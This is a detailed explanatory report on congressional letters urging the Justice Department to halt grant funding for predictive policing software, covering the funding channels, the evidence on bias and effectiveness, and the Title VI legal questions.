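# Ron Wyden's campaign against federal funding of predictive policing software

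## What did Wyden and his co-signers ask the Justice Department to do?

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, have twice led a group of lawmakers in asking the US Justice Department to stop paying for predictive policing software unless the department could guarantee certain safeguards. Their letters to Attorney General Merrick Garland are dated 15 April 2021 and 24 January 2024. Most American police departments answer to a city or county, so the lawmakers focused on grant money, which the federal government does control.

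Predictive policing uses statistical or machine-learning methods to estimate where and when crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved. Place-based tools forecast crime locations, while person-based tools score or list individuals as likely offenders or victims. Los Angeles used both, and the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) shows what officers received from each.

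PredPol, a commercial product, was place-based. Its algorithm used ten years of crime records (the type, place, date and time of each crime, and nothing about individuals) to mark red boxes on a map for each 12-hour period. Officers with no radio call to answer drove to the boxes to be seen there. The Los Angeles police used it only for car theft and theft from cars.

Under Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, analysts picked candidates for a list of "Chronic Offenders" from arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people on the street. They gave a candidate five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on the record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The twelve highest scorers in each police area made the list.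 Officers could get a bulletin on each of them with a photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history, and a warning that being listed was not grounds for a stop. They might then send the person a letter, knock on the door or check on parole conditions. LASER also targeted places, with patrol zones that analysts drew over heat maps of gun crime.

The letters use the term predictive policing to cover more than artificial intelligence, including programs like LASER, whose arithmetic could be done by hand. In 2021 the signers asked the Department to say which of the tools it funded ran on "simple formulas" and which on machine learning.

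### How federal money reaches the software

The Justice Department helped start the field as well as fund it. In 2009 its research arm, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), made seven planning awards for predictive policing totaling $1,150,845, according to its award list (National Institute of Justice, 2009). Los Angeles received $200,000, and the other recipients included Boston, Chicago and New York. That November the NIJ and the Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA), the Department's grant-making office for local law enforcement, held a symposium on predictive policing in Los Angeles. Officials called it the first of its kind in the country and "a springboard for action" in *Predictive Policing*, a Justice Department blog post from that week. In 2011 Chicago received a further $1.5 million and Shreveport, Louisiana, another of the seven sites, received $516,474, according to the NIJ's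 *Predictive Policing Symposiums*.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police surveillance, wrote in The Conversation that NIJ has given $10 million to predictive policing projects since 2009. The awards above come to just under a third of that. Ferguson emphasizes the sequence of funding more than the total. In his account, NIJ seed money let academics and start-ups test what had been a theory, companies formed expecting grants to cover their early expenses, and BJA helped police departments buy a product once it had grown enough.

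The symposium participants' view of what they were launching seems odd now. *Predictive Policing*, Pearsall's article for NIJ's own journal, reported that the methods "do not identify specific individuals" and only anticipate times and places. BJA awarded its first grant for LASER in the same year as the symposium.

That grant came through the Smart Policing Initiative (SPI, later renamed Strategies for Policing Innovation), a competitive programme that the Bureau of Justice Assistance (BJA) launched in 2009. Police departments apply with a project and must take on a research partner to evaluate it. CNA's *Five Core Strategies of Smart Policing* (2025) says this requirement sets SPI apart from other federal grants. A 2012 BJA fact sheet counts 31 awards to 28 agencies in the first three years, for a little over $11 million. Not all of that money went to forecasting, since some grantees were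 working on prescription drug abuse or street robbery. For the same reason, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)'s figure of nearly $60 million for "smart policing"-type grants since 2009 can't be read as spending on prediction.

LASER received $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014. About $413,000 of the money went to the research partner, Justice & Security Strategies, which helped design the programme and wrote its evaluations. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General knew of no other evaluations. SPI's evaluation requirement is a weaker check than it sounds when the evaluator helped design the programme.

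By far the biggest channel is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant Program, or JAG, which distributes money by formula rather than by competition. Half of a state's share depends on its population and half on its reported violent crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program* (2025). BJA sends 40 percent of that share directly to local governments and the rest to the state, which must pass part of it on. Recipients can spend the money on equipment, staff, training or information systems across nine broad purposes, including "technology improvement". JAG has averaged $360 million a year since 2011, not counting money Congress set aside for other programmes.

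A software subscription is very hard to spot in a funding stream of that size. The Bureau of Justice Assistance made a JAG award of $17,560 for a one-year trial of PredPol in San Diego County (*Predictive Policing Pilot Project*, 2013). It also put $13,279 towards a subscription in Los Angeles County (*PredPol Crime Prediction Project*, 2014) and $12,805 towards another in the same county (*Subscription service for July 1, 2016 through June 30, 2017*, 2016). A local government qualifies for a direct JAG award only if its share is at least $10,000, so these are close to the smallest direct awards. The city of Los Angeles, PredPol's best-known customer, is a poor example of this funding. Ferguson writes that the bureau paid for police departments to test PredPol in its early years, but by 2019 the Los Angeles police were getting the software free.

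### The 2021 letter

The Office of Senator Ron Wyden, in *Wyden, Democrats Question DOJ Funding of Unproven Predictive Policing Technology* (2021), named eight signers, all Democrats: Wyden, Elizabeth Warren, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley, Alex Padilla and Raphael Warnock from the Senate, and Clarke and Sheila Jackson Lee from the House. (A later article, Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits*, puts the letter in 2020 and leaves out Warren. The release has it right.)

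Wyden and his co-signers argued that these tools had spread without anyone checking whether they worked or whom they hurt. Nextgov's *Democrats Question Justice Department on Use of Predictive Policing Algorithms* (2021) quotes them as saying that auditors had found "major problems with their effectiveness and reliability". They also pointed to a study of departments whose forecasts drew on "dirty data", meaning records produced by unlawful police practices. As quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Lawmakers Pressure DOJ Over Funding of Predictive Policing Tools*, they feared violations of the constitutional rights to "equal protection and due process" and objected to "untested black box algorithms".

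Most of the letter, though, consists of ten numbered questions, to be answered by 28 May 2021. The signers first asked whether the Department had ever analysed these technologies for compliance with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They wanted a yearly account of all federal money spent on developing or using predictive policing algorithms from fiscal year 2010 to 2020, including through SPI and JAG, and a second account for the databases and "data fusion centers" that feed the algorithms. They also asked which jurisdictions had run such tools on Justice Department money, which products they had used and for how long.

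In one question, Wyden and his co-signers asked whether the Department required tools to be checked for efficacy, validity, reliability and bias both before and after police began using them, whether vendors had to hand over validation studies, and whether operators were trained in the software's limits. They also asked about cost-benefit analysis, any study of the effect on protected groups nationwide, and guidance on evidence and legal discovery. Other questions were whether a person could challenge a police decision based on a prediction, and whether the Department had ever withdrawn support from a programme over such concerns.

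The signers asked the Justice Department to help ensure that any algorithm in use was "fully documented", underwent "ongoing, independent audits by experts" and gave due process to the people it affected. If the Department could not ensure this, they wrote, it "should halt any funding" for developing and deploying the tools.

The Los Angeles review shows why documentation and due process mattered. When the inspector general's staff visited eight police areas that used LASER, two were not using the points system, and five were adding people on informal referrals from officers. Four areas sent letters to the people on the list, but the other four did not, which made it hard for people there to learn they were listed and contest it.

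### The 2024 letter

The Department replied on 14 January 2022, and the lawmakers took the reply as proof that its policies ensured none of this. Two years later, Wyden, Clarke, Merkley, Padilla and Markey signed a second letter, joined by Senators Peter Welch of Vermont and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania. Some coverage dates the letter to 29 January, when Wyden's office made it public, but FedScoop's *Democratic lawmakers call on DOJ to stop funding predictive policing systems* confirms that the lawmakers had sent it the week before.

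In the letter that the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2024) published, the signers assert that predictive policing does not reduce crime and worsens the unequal treatment of Americans of color. They describe a "dangerous feedback loop", in which police go to an area because of a prediction and record more crime there, and the new records strengthen the prediction. They also cite Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programmes. They read Title VI as covering unintentional discrimination too, and as requiring the Department to review its grantees and investigate when something looks wrong.

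Their main demand was therefore that the Department pause grants to police agencies "that could be used to procure or implement predictive policing technologies", whether person-based or place-based, until it could ensure that its grantees complied with Title VI.

Read literally, that phrase covers nearly every JAG grant to the police, since JAG money can buy almost anything a department needs and so could pay for forecasting software. A literal pause would have frozen hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The signers probably meant something narrower. They open by asking for a halt to grants "for predictive policing systems", and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Clarke Press Justice Department to End Funding* (2024) states that nobody should buy the software with federal funds until it has met certain tests. On that reading, JAG would continue, but recipients could not spend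 the money on predictive policing software. The Department can enforce such a rule only if it knows what recipients buy, and it had told the lawmakers in 2022 that it did not know how much JAG money had gone to predictive policing. The signers therefore also asked for "a thorough inventory" of all such grants since 2009.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence had given the Department a year to report on AI in criminal justice. Nextgov's *Stop funding predictive policing tech without 'evidence standards,' lawmakers tell DOJ* notes that the report was to include "crime forecasting and predictive policing". The signers also asked that this report assess how accurate the models are across protected groups, whether anyone can interpret them, how valid they are, and how much company secrecy hinders these assessments. They wanted it to recommend whether and how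 police could use the tools without discriminatory effects.

If the Department still intended to fund predictive policing after that, the lawmakers wanted it to adopt five policies. It would set evidence standards for judging whether a particular use of a product carried an unacceptable risk of discriminatory impact, and reject any application that failed them. It would regularly review the police departments that received grants, checking for discrimination and for enough transparency that individuals and communities could challenge the tool's use. It would cut off predictive policing grants to departments that violated Title VI, and it would keep a complete public record of the grants and reviews. The lawmakers asked for a written answer by 1 March 2024.

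### How the demands changed, and where they stopped

In 2021 the lawmakers mostly asked questions, and they wanted funding to stop only if the Department found that it could not provide the safeguards. In 2024 they asked the Department to stop funding until it could provide them. Compliance with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the first item on their 2021 list of questions, became their legal ground for the pause.

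In 2021 the signers asked whether the Department tested these tools for efficacy and required cost-benefit analyses, but none of the five policies requested in 2024 makes crime reduction a condition of funding, even though the lawmakers had just asserted that the tools do not reduce crime. The "ongoing evaluations" they called for might cover it, but the standards are about discriminatory risk. Wyden's press office went further than the letter, with a headline demanding that the software be "Proven to Be Effective" before federal money could buy it. Under the letter's standards, a police department could well get funding for software that is ineffective but not discriminatory.

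Neither letter asks for a permanent ban, though some of the campaign's allies wanted one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed the 2021 letter but repeated its view that law enforcement should not be allowed to use the technology at all. EFF argues that police make a disproportionate number of arrests in Black neighborhoods, so arrest data are biased even with every mention of race removed. If so, no audit will produce an unbiased product, and a halt "until" the tools pass is effectively a permanent ban. The 2024 signers describe the data in much the same terms as EFF, so their remedy looks mild, but it is still coherent because testing each product across protected groups can show whether the bias in the records has reached the forecasts. EPIC took a similar position, asking the Department to suspend grants temporarily while it studied the matter and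 to require proof of non-discrimination before use.

In practice, a funding halt is much weaker than a ban. A city can still buy the software with its own money, and withholding grants would not by itself have affected the PredPol licence that Los Angeles was getting for free.

Wyden went further in comments to Gizmodo than in the letters. In March 2022, after seeing the Department's reply, he said that without better answers Congress "should debate whether these programs should be allowed at all", apart from whether taxpayers should fund them. He did not say which side he would take. The second letter, written almost two years later, returned to conditions on grants.

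Ferguson argues that the target was too small. He says the Department funded predictive policing before anyone had seriously asked who would be affected, whether the effects would be discriminatory or whether it worked, and was doing the same with other technology. In a quick look through public grant records, he found roughly $3 million for facial recognition, $8 million for the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter and $13 million for real-time crime centers, which bring cameras, license plate readers and 911 calls together in one control room. Wyden had made a similar connection in August 2021, when he responded to an Associated Press investigation of ShotSpotter. Mendoza and Tarm's *Senators question DOJ funding for AI-powered policing tech* quotes him warning that AI-backed tools could raise the chance of "sending innocent people to prison". The 2021 question about databases and fusion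 centers touched on this wider range of technology, but the 2024 letter contains no similar question. Ferguson observes that a real-time crime center can produce forecasts as a by-product of the data it collects. Standards that screen products sold as predictive policing could miss it.

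## Does the evidence support the letters' claims about bias and crime?

The signers of the 2024 letter claimed that biased policing has distorted the records behind the forecasts, that the forecasts then create a feedback loop, and that the tools do not reduce crime. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tool based on skewed records could still prevent burglaries. The evidence is strongest for the claim about records, weaker for the feedback loop, which researchers have mostly shown in simulations, and weakest for the claim that the tools do not reduce crime.

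### Distorted records

In the text that Senator Ron Wyden's office published, the signers blame "falsified crime reports and disproportionate arrests of people of color". Their best support is *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), which they had cited in 2021. The study identified thirteen places, including Chicago, New Orleans, New York and Maricopa County in Arizona, where police were developing or using a predictive system in the same years that investigators or courts documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from those years were available to train or inform the system. For the other four, the public evidence was inconclusive. According to Gizmodo, at least five of the departments that probably relied on such data had paid for their forecasting partly with Justice Department grants.

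Police departments and vendors disclose so little that Richardson and colleagues could rarely establish which records a system had used. They concede that it is difficult to "draw a straight line" from the dirty data to the deployed systems. They did not test any forecasts, so they cannot say how inaccurate the forecasts were.

The evidence supports the lawmakers' charge of bias most strongly for tools like Chicago's Strategic Subject List. The list, a person-based tool developed with money from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Three of its eight variables counted past arrests, whether or not a conviction followed. In the same period, Justice Department investigators concluded that unconstitutional conduct by the Chicago police fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. By 2017, 56 percent of Black men under 30 in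 the city had a score.

The charge of bias is harder to make against PredPol, which left out drug offences and traffic citations and relied mainly on crimes that victims report. This removes much of the officers' discretion, but they still decide what to record and how to classify it. Richardson and colleagues note that the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Relying on victims' reports can also understate crime in neighborhoods that distrust the police and rarely call them. The 2024 signers assert that the tools over-predict crime in Black and Latino neighborhoods and under-predict it in white ones. Showing this would require a measure of crime that does not come from the police, and for most offences no such local measure exists.

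### The feedback loop

In a hypothetical example of the loop, two areas have the same amount of crime, but police records hold 60 past crimes for the first and 40 for the second. The police patrol only the first area because it has more recorded crime, and they record 10 crimes a day there while nobody records any in the second. After ten days the totals are 160 and 40, and the first area's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 percent. If this continues, the share will approach 100 percent.

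If residents of the second area report 5 crimes a day, the totals after ten days are 160 and 90. The first area's share is then 64 percent, and it can never pass two-thirds. The correct share is 50 percent throughout, so reports from the public limit the error but don't remove it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They combined a national survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug users were spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at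 roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

These results show skewed records producing skewed forecasts, but not yet a feedback loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. It then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already picked. However, nobody had measured the 20 percent increase in the field.

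PredPol's defenders objected that the company does not forecast drug crime and uses crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Isaac answered that their Oakland data were crime reports too, and that calls from the public also vary between neighborhoods for reasons other than crime. This is a fair defence of the mechanism they proposed, but it doesn't show how large the distortion would be for burglary or car theft, since victims of those crimes have a reason to call the police and few people report their own drug use.

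*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force with one officer and two areas as an urn of colored balls, with one color for each area. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color is added. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the mix of colors settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, rather than at an even split. When the rates differ even slightly, the model ends up sending every patrol to the area with more crime. This happens, for example, if the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other.

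Residents' reports soften this result, as in the invented example. Let $s$ be the quieter area's true share of crime, and let $k$ be the weighted total of reported crime divided by the weighted gap between the areas in discovered crime. The quieter area's long-run share of patrols is then

$$x = \frac{1+k}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+k}{2}\right)^2 - sk}$$

Ensign and colleagues took estimated drug incidents for the two Oakland areas with the most police records: 3.69 a day in one and 2.82 in the other. The busier area should therefore get 56.7 percent of patrols. When the model counts only the crimes that officers discover, that area gets all the patrols. With equal weight on discovered and reported crime, $s$ is 0.433 and $k$ is about 7.5, so the formula gives the busier area about 60 percent, which is slightly too high. But this calculation favors the software, because it assumes that residents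 everywhere report crime at its true rate.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discounts the crimes police discover in an area according to how often officers are there. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one of two areas, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. It can do this before the data enter the software, so it does not need access to the program's inner workings. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in simulation, the forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio, with considerable noise. The department has to know which crimes its officers discovered and which ones residents reported. The correction may also fail where reporting itself is skewed, which is close to the situation the lawmakers describe.

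The simulations show that the feedback loop the lawmakers warned of can happen, especially where officers generate the data themselves, but they do not show that it happens wherever police use the software.

### What PredPol recommended, and whom police arrested

In June 2020 journalists first downloaded a large set of real predictions, which PredPol had left on an unsecured server. In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. By the reporters' count, the software could have directed patrols affecting more than one in 33 US residents.

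The reporters matched each prediction, a box 500 feet on a side, to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the most-targeted 5 percent of block groups in each jurisdiction with the jurisdiction as a whole. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas than of the jurisdiction. White residents were over-represented in eight, and low-income households in 27. The pattern was weaker across all block groups, where the median correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of residents was 0.16, and for the white share it was −0.26.

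Since a block group is much bigger than a prediction box, The Markup also looked at individual blocks within 135 block groups with fairly stable populations. In 66 percent of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. If anything, analyzing whole block groups had hidden some of the disparity. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend, in some cases because the boxes fell on shopping-center parking lots or main roads in wealthier districts.

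Brian MacDonald, chief executive of the company (by then renamed Geolitica), called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that police in Jacksonville, Texas, had doubled up some shifts, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports the company had generated after those departments stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside each department's confirmed dates of use, but they kept Jacksonville's because its police had received them. MacDonald's more serious answer was that the software sent more patrols to some neighborhoods because people there reported more crime.

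The analysis does not refute him on that, because the reporters could not check whether predicted crimes had happened. They documented a disparity in where the software recommended patrols, but did not show that the forecasts were wrong. The disparity was also partly the company's choice. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, a team led by one of PredPol's founders found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The team devised a version that reduced the gap but was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, arguing that it would take protection away from the neighborhoods with the most victims. Some police departments also ignored the company's advice against forecasting drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions.

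The main evidence on the company's side comes from a randomized trial. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest records from three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol in their spare time. The map was randomly assigned to be either the algorithm's or a crime analyst's, and the officers did not know which they had. Over 510 days, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

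Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. But more crime took place in those boxes, and arrests per reported crime were about the same or lower. In the Foothill division, the rate was 8.5 percent on the algorithm's days and 14.9 percent on the analysts' days.

Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded PredPol, as they disclose in the paper. The study's design is still sound, and its main limitation is that it compared the algorithm with analysts who had access to the same crime reports. If the analysts' maps already sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, an algorithm that did the same would pass this test. The study also measured only arrests, which make up 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles police's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public, so an increase in stops and searches that ended without an arrest would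 not appear in the data. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that comparing arrest proportions cannot show whether the arrests were fair to begin with. They limit their conclusion to forecasts of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and suggest pessimism about tools that use arrests or personal information.

The trial and the journalists' analysis don't really conflict. PredPol recommended heavier patrols in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and human analysts working from the same reports may well have done so too. This undercuts the vendor's promise to take bias out of policing. It also complicates the lawmakers' case, because a police department that loses its software goes back to its analysts.

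Officers may have largely ignored PredPol's predictions, which is another reason to doubt that the software drove a strong feedback loop in practice. In the 11 departments that gave The Markup arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show officers responding to less than 2 percent of predictions, although the department may not have logged every visit.

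### Do the tools reduce crime?

The best-known test of accuracy also used Plainfield data. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for the city against later crime reports, and less than 1 percent matched. The Markup's *Prediction: Bias* series describes the algorithm as right less than 1 percent of the time.

A match rate doesn't measure prevention, because a prediction counts as a miss if the patrol car it sends scares off a burglar. Deterrence is a weak explanation for the low rate in Plainfield, where officers seem to have ignored nearly all the predictions. But any single city block is likely to be quiet during a given shift, so even a good method would miss most of the time. It is more useful to compare the algorithm's choice of blocks with an analyst's, and in the Los Angeles trial the algorithm correctly predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did.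 The Plainfield figure does show that a prediction gives an officer almost no reason to suspect a person standing in the predicted area.

To measure whether predictive software prevents crime, researchers have to compare crime with and without it, and separate its effect from that of the patrols. There is good evidence for hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on small high-crime places. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, start from the premise that it works. The National Academies of Sciences came to a similar view in a 2018 review of proactive policing, but found too few rigorous studies to judge predictive software. Because the patrols alone may reduce crime, a trial that compares forecast-led patrols with no extra patrols could show a benefit even if the forecasts were no better than a map of past crimes.

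Mohler and colleagues made the right comparison, testing the algorithm's maps against analysts' maps in the same Los Angeles experiment that later supplied the arrest data. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts'. Only the algorithm's drop was statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues write that the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the algorithm's drop was larger than the analysts', although the introduction to the same paper says the software doubled the benefit.

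CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's own guide to program evaluations, describes the 7.4 percent as a reduction relative to the analysts' patrols and calls the difference statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with what two of the trial's researchers wrote in 2018. A police chief who consulted the site before applying for a grant would have gotten too favorable a view of the trial's results.

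The National Institute of Justice funded a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which police ran special operations against property crime, using predictive maps in some districts and conventional maps in others. RAND, the research institute that evaluated the trial, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictive maps. But the trial included only a few districts, and they did not fully carry out the plan, so RAND could easily have missed a modest benefit.

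A randomized trial in Philadelphia, which the Institute also funded, tested different ways of policing the predicted areas. Patrols in marked cars reduced expected property crime by 40 percent over the following eight hours, and no other approach produced a meaningful reduction. Crime counts in the small grid squares were so low that the estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers doubted that the effect was big enough to change property crime across a district. Even if the 40 percent figure is accurate, it measures the effect of visible police cars and doesn't show that forecasts beat an ordinary hot spots map.

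Chicago's person-based list had the worst results. Richardson and colleagues summarize RAND's evaluation of an early version, which found that the list neither reduced gun violence nor made the people on it less likely to become victims. In the following year, people on the list were 50 percent more likely than similar people off it to have at least one "contact card", the form that Chicago officers fill out after a street stop. Most officers had received no guidance on what to do with the names, so a list tied to jobs or counselling might have done better. Still, the federally funded list brought more police contact and no measurable gain in safety, which is very close to what the lawmakers feared.

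All of these trials tested tools from the 2010s, and Geolitica closed in 2023, so the trials can't show how well a product on sale in 2026 forecasts crime. A newer model would still have to beat an analyst with a hot spots map. The Philadelphia researchers also had too few crimes in each small area to detect a change, and better software does not solve that problem.

Wyden and his colleagues described this evidence differently in 2021 and 2024. In announcing the 2021 letter, Wyden's office said that "multiple audits" had found "no evidence" that the systems were effective at preventing crime. In the 2024 letter, the signers wrote that "mounting evidence" indicates the technologies "do not reduce crime". The 2021 wording is closer to what the studies found, but it is slightly too strong, because crime did fall in Los Angeles when officers followed the algorithm's maps. More exactly, nobody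 has shown that the software adds anything to ordinary hot spots patrol. The 2024 claim goes too far, because a lack of proof that the tools reduce crime does not show that they fail to. The evidence on Chicago's list comes closest to supporting that claim, but the trials of place-based tools were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

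## Does Title VI require the Department to stop the funding?

The 2024 signers read Title VI as banning even unintentional discrimination and requiring the Department to check that its grantees comply. The Department had not shown that it ever checked their use of predictive policing, so the signers wanted the grants paused until it could confirm that the recipients were complying.

When Wyden and the other lawmakers wrote to the Department, its regulations prohibited unintentional discrimination, but Title VI, the statute they cited, did not. Their complaint about missing reviews was stronger than they could have known. Their request for a pause in funding was the weak part of their case, because Title VI allows an agency to cut off money only after a finding against a particular recipient. In December 2025 the Department repealed the regulation their argument depended on.

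### Unintentional discrimination

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English, the Supreme Court treated it as settled that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination.

The wider rule was in section 42.104(b)(2) of the Department's regulations. From 1966 it barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect of" discriminating (Department of Justice, 2025). Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a disproportionate effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The regulation suited the lawmakers' purpose because a forecast used to decide where officers patrol is easily a "method of administration", and nobody would have had to show that a police chief or a programmer meant to single out Black residents.

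But in *Sandoval* the justices also held, five to four, that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, because the regulations forbade conduct that the statute permits. They assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid. After 2001, a resident who thought the software sent too many officers to her street could sue under Title VI only if she could prove intent. Without that proof, she could complain to the Department, but if it did nothing, she usually had no further recourse. This is why the lawmakers took a complaint about city police to the Attorney General.

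Courts rarely force an agency to act on such complaints. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the government to begin enforcing Title VI against segregated schools and colleges that officials had already found in violation. In 1990 the same court ended that litigation, holding that the plaintiffs had no right to sue the government over how it supervised its grantees.

JAG money is also subject to a second nondiscrimination rule, which the signers did not mention. The Safe Streets Act of 1968, which now contains JAG, bans discrimination in the programmes it funds, and its ban covers religion and sex as well as the grounds in Title VI. The Department's regulation under that act, which FindLaw reproduces, also bars methods that "have the effect" of discriminating. Unlike Title VI, the act expressly lets an injured person sue after taking the complaint to the government. This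 right to sue may not get around *Sandoval*, because the act's ban is worded much like Title VI's and a court could well decide that it too covers only intentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs would then be unable to use the effects rule.

### How often the Department checked

A separate section of the Department's Title VI regulations requires it to review recipients and investigate promptly, and the signers described these duties correctly. They inferred that the Department had neglected them from its 2022 reply, which did not mention investigating any city over JAG-funded software. That omission is weak evidence on its own, but it counts for more here because the Department did not know which cities had bought the software and could hardly have been reviewing them for it.

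The Department of Justice itself provided better evidence when it repealed its disparate-impact rules. It reported about 21,600 awards over four years, worth $19.6 billion. It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or roughly one for every 200 awards. It did not track how many were about disparate impact alone, and it called its enforcement of those rules since *Sandoval* "minimal and sporadic". The Department had a motive to admit this, because it was arguing that few people could have relied on the rules. Still, it came close to conceding the signers' charge of "long-ignored Title VI obligations".

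EPIC had made the Title VI case a year and a half before the 2024 letter. President Biden's May 2022 order on policing required a study of predictive algorithms and biometric tools. In *Executive Order 14074 and Title VI Compliance* (2022), a letter dated 6 July, EPIC asked Garland to use the study to establish what the Department had funded since 2009 and whether police agencies complied with Title VI. EPIC argued that nobody could apply Title VI meaningfully without a clear account of the money. It cited the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, which used a federally funded prediction tool to monitor and harass families.

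The temporary halt that EPIC requested would also have covered biometric tools. EPIC proposed that federally funded technology be "affirmatively and empirically shown to be nondiscriminatory". This standard was stricter than the disparate-impact regulations, which allowed a police department to use a tool until someone showed that it did harm. The 2024 signers asked for a similar standard, but they would have allowed a tool if its risk of discriminatory impact was acceptable.

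### One city under the disparate-impact test

The legal test varies by field, but it generally has the three parts that Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) describes. First, the complainant needs statistical evidence that a particular policy caused a significant adverse effect on a protected group. The recipient can then answer that the policy serves a legitimate goal. If it does, the complainant must show that a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same goal.

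Suppose a city has 60,000 Black residents and 140,000 others, and it spends JAG money on software that picks blocks for extra patrol. In the first year, officers on these patrols stop Black residents 3,000 times and other residents 2,800 times. That is 50 stops per 1,000 Black residents and 20 per 1,000 others, a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

This disparity is large, but the complainant has to show that the software caused it. In the previous year, analysts drew the maps and officers patrolled for the same number of hours. They made 2,400 stops of Black residents and 2,800 of others, a ratio of 2 to 1. So the software accounts for at most 600 extra stops, and an investigator would want more than one year's data before blaming it even for those. The complainant also has to show that the effect is harmful. The city will say that extra patrols protect the people who live nearby, so the complaint should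 concentrate on stops that turned up nothing.

The city then answers that it bought the software to prevent burglaries, which is clearly a legitimate goal, and that burglaries fell by 5 percent. If burglaries had also fallen by 5 percent under the analysts' maps, going back to those maps is a less discriminatory alternative, and the city loses. The complainant might also propose keeping the forecasts but sending marked cars to the chosen blocks to be visible, without telling officers to stop people. This was the only tactic that seemed to work in the Philadelphia trial.

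Crime reduction, which the signers left out of their funding conditions, matters a great deal under this test. Once a complainant has shown a disparity, a police department has very little defense for the software unless it can show some benefit over an ordinary hot spots map. The comparison with analysts can also help the police, because in the Los Angeles trial the racial proportions of arrests were about the same with the software's maps as with the analysts' maps. A complainant with similar figures would have to challenge the patrols themselves, and ending the software grant would not cure that violation.

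### Cutting off the money

Before an agency ends a grant or refuses a new one for noncompliance, Title VI requires it to tell the recipient what is wrong and determine that it cannot secure compliance voluntarily. It must also offer a hearing and make an express finding, on the record, that the recipient broke the rules. Then it must report to the House and Senate committees responsible for the programme and wait 30 days. The agency can cut funding only to the recipient at fault, and only for the programme, or part of a programme, in which the violation occurred. It can also enforce Title VI by other lawful means, such as a lawsuit.

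One of the signers' five policies, ending predictive policing grants to recipients "found to be out of compliance", fits this procedure well. The pause does not fit, because it would come before any finding and would cover police departments that nobody had accused of anything. The signers wanted the money withheld because the Department had failed to check, but under Title VI that failure is only a reason to start checking.

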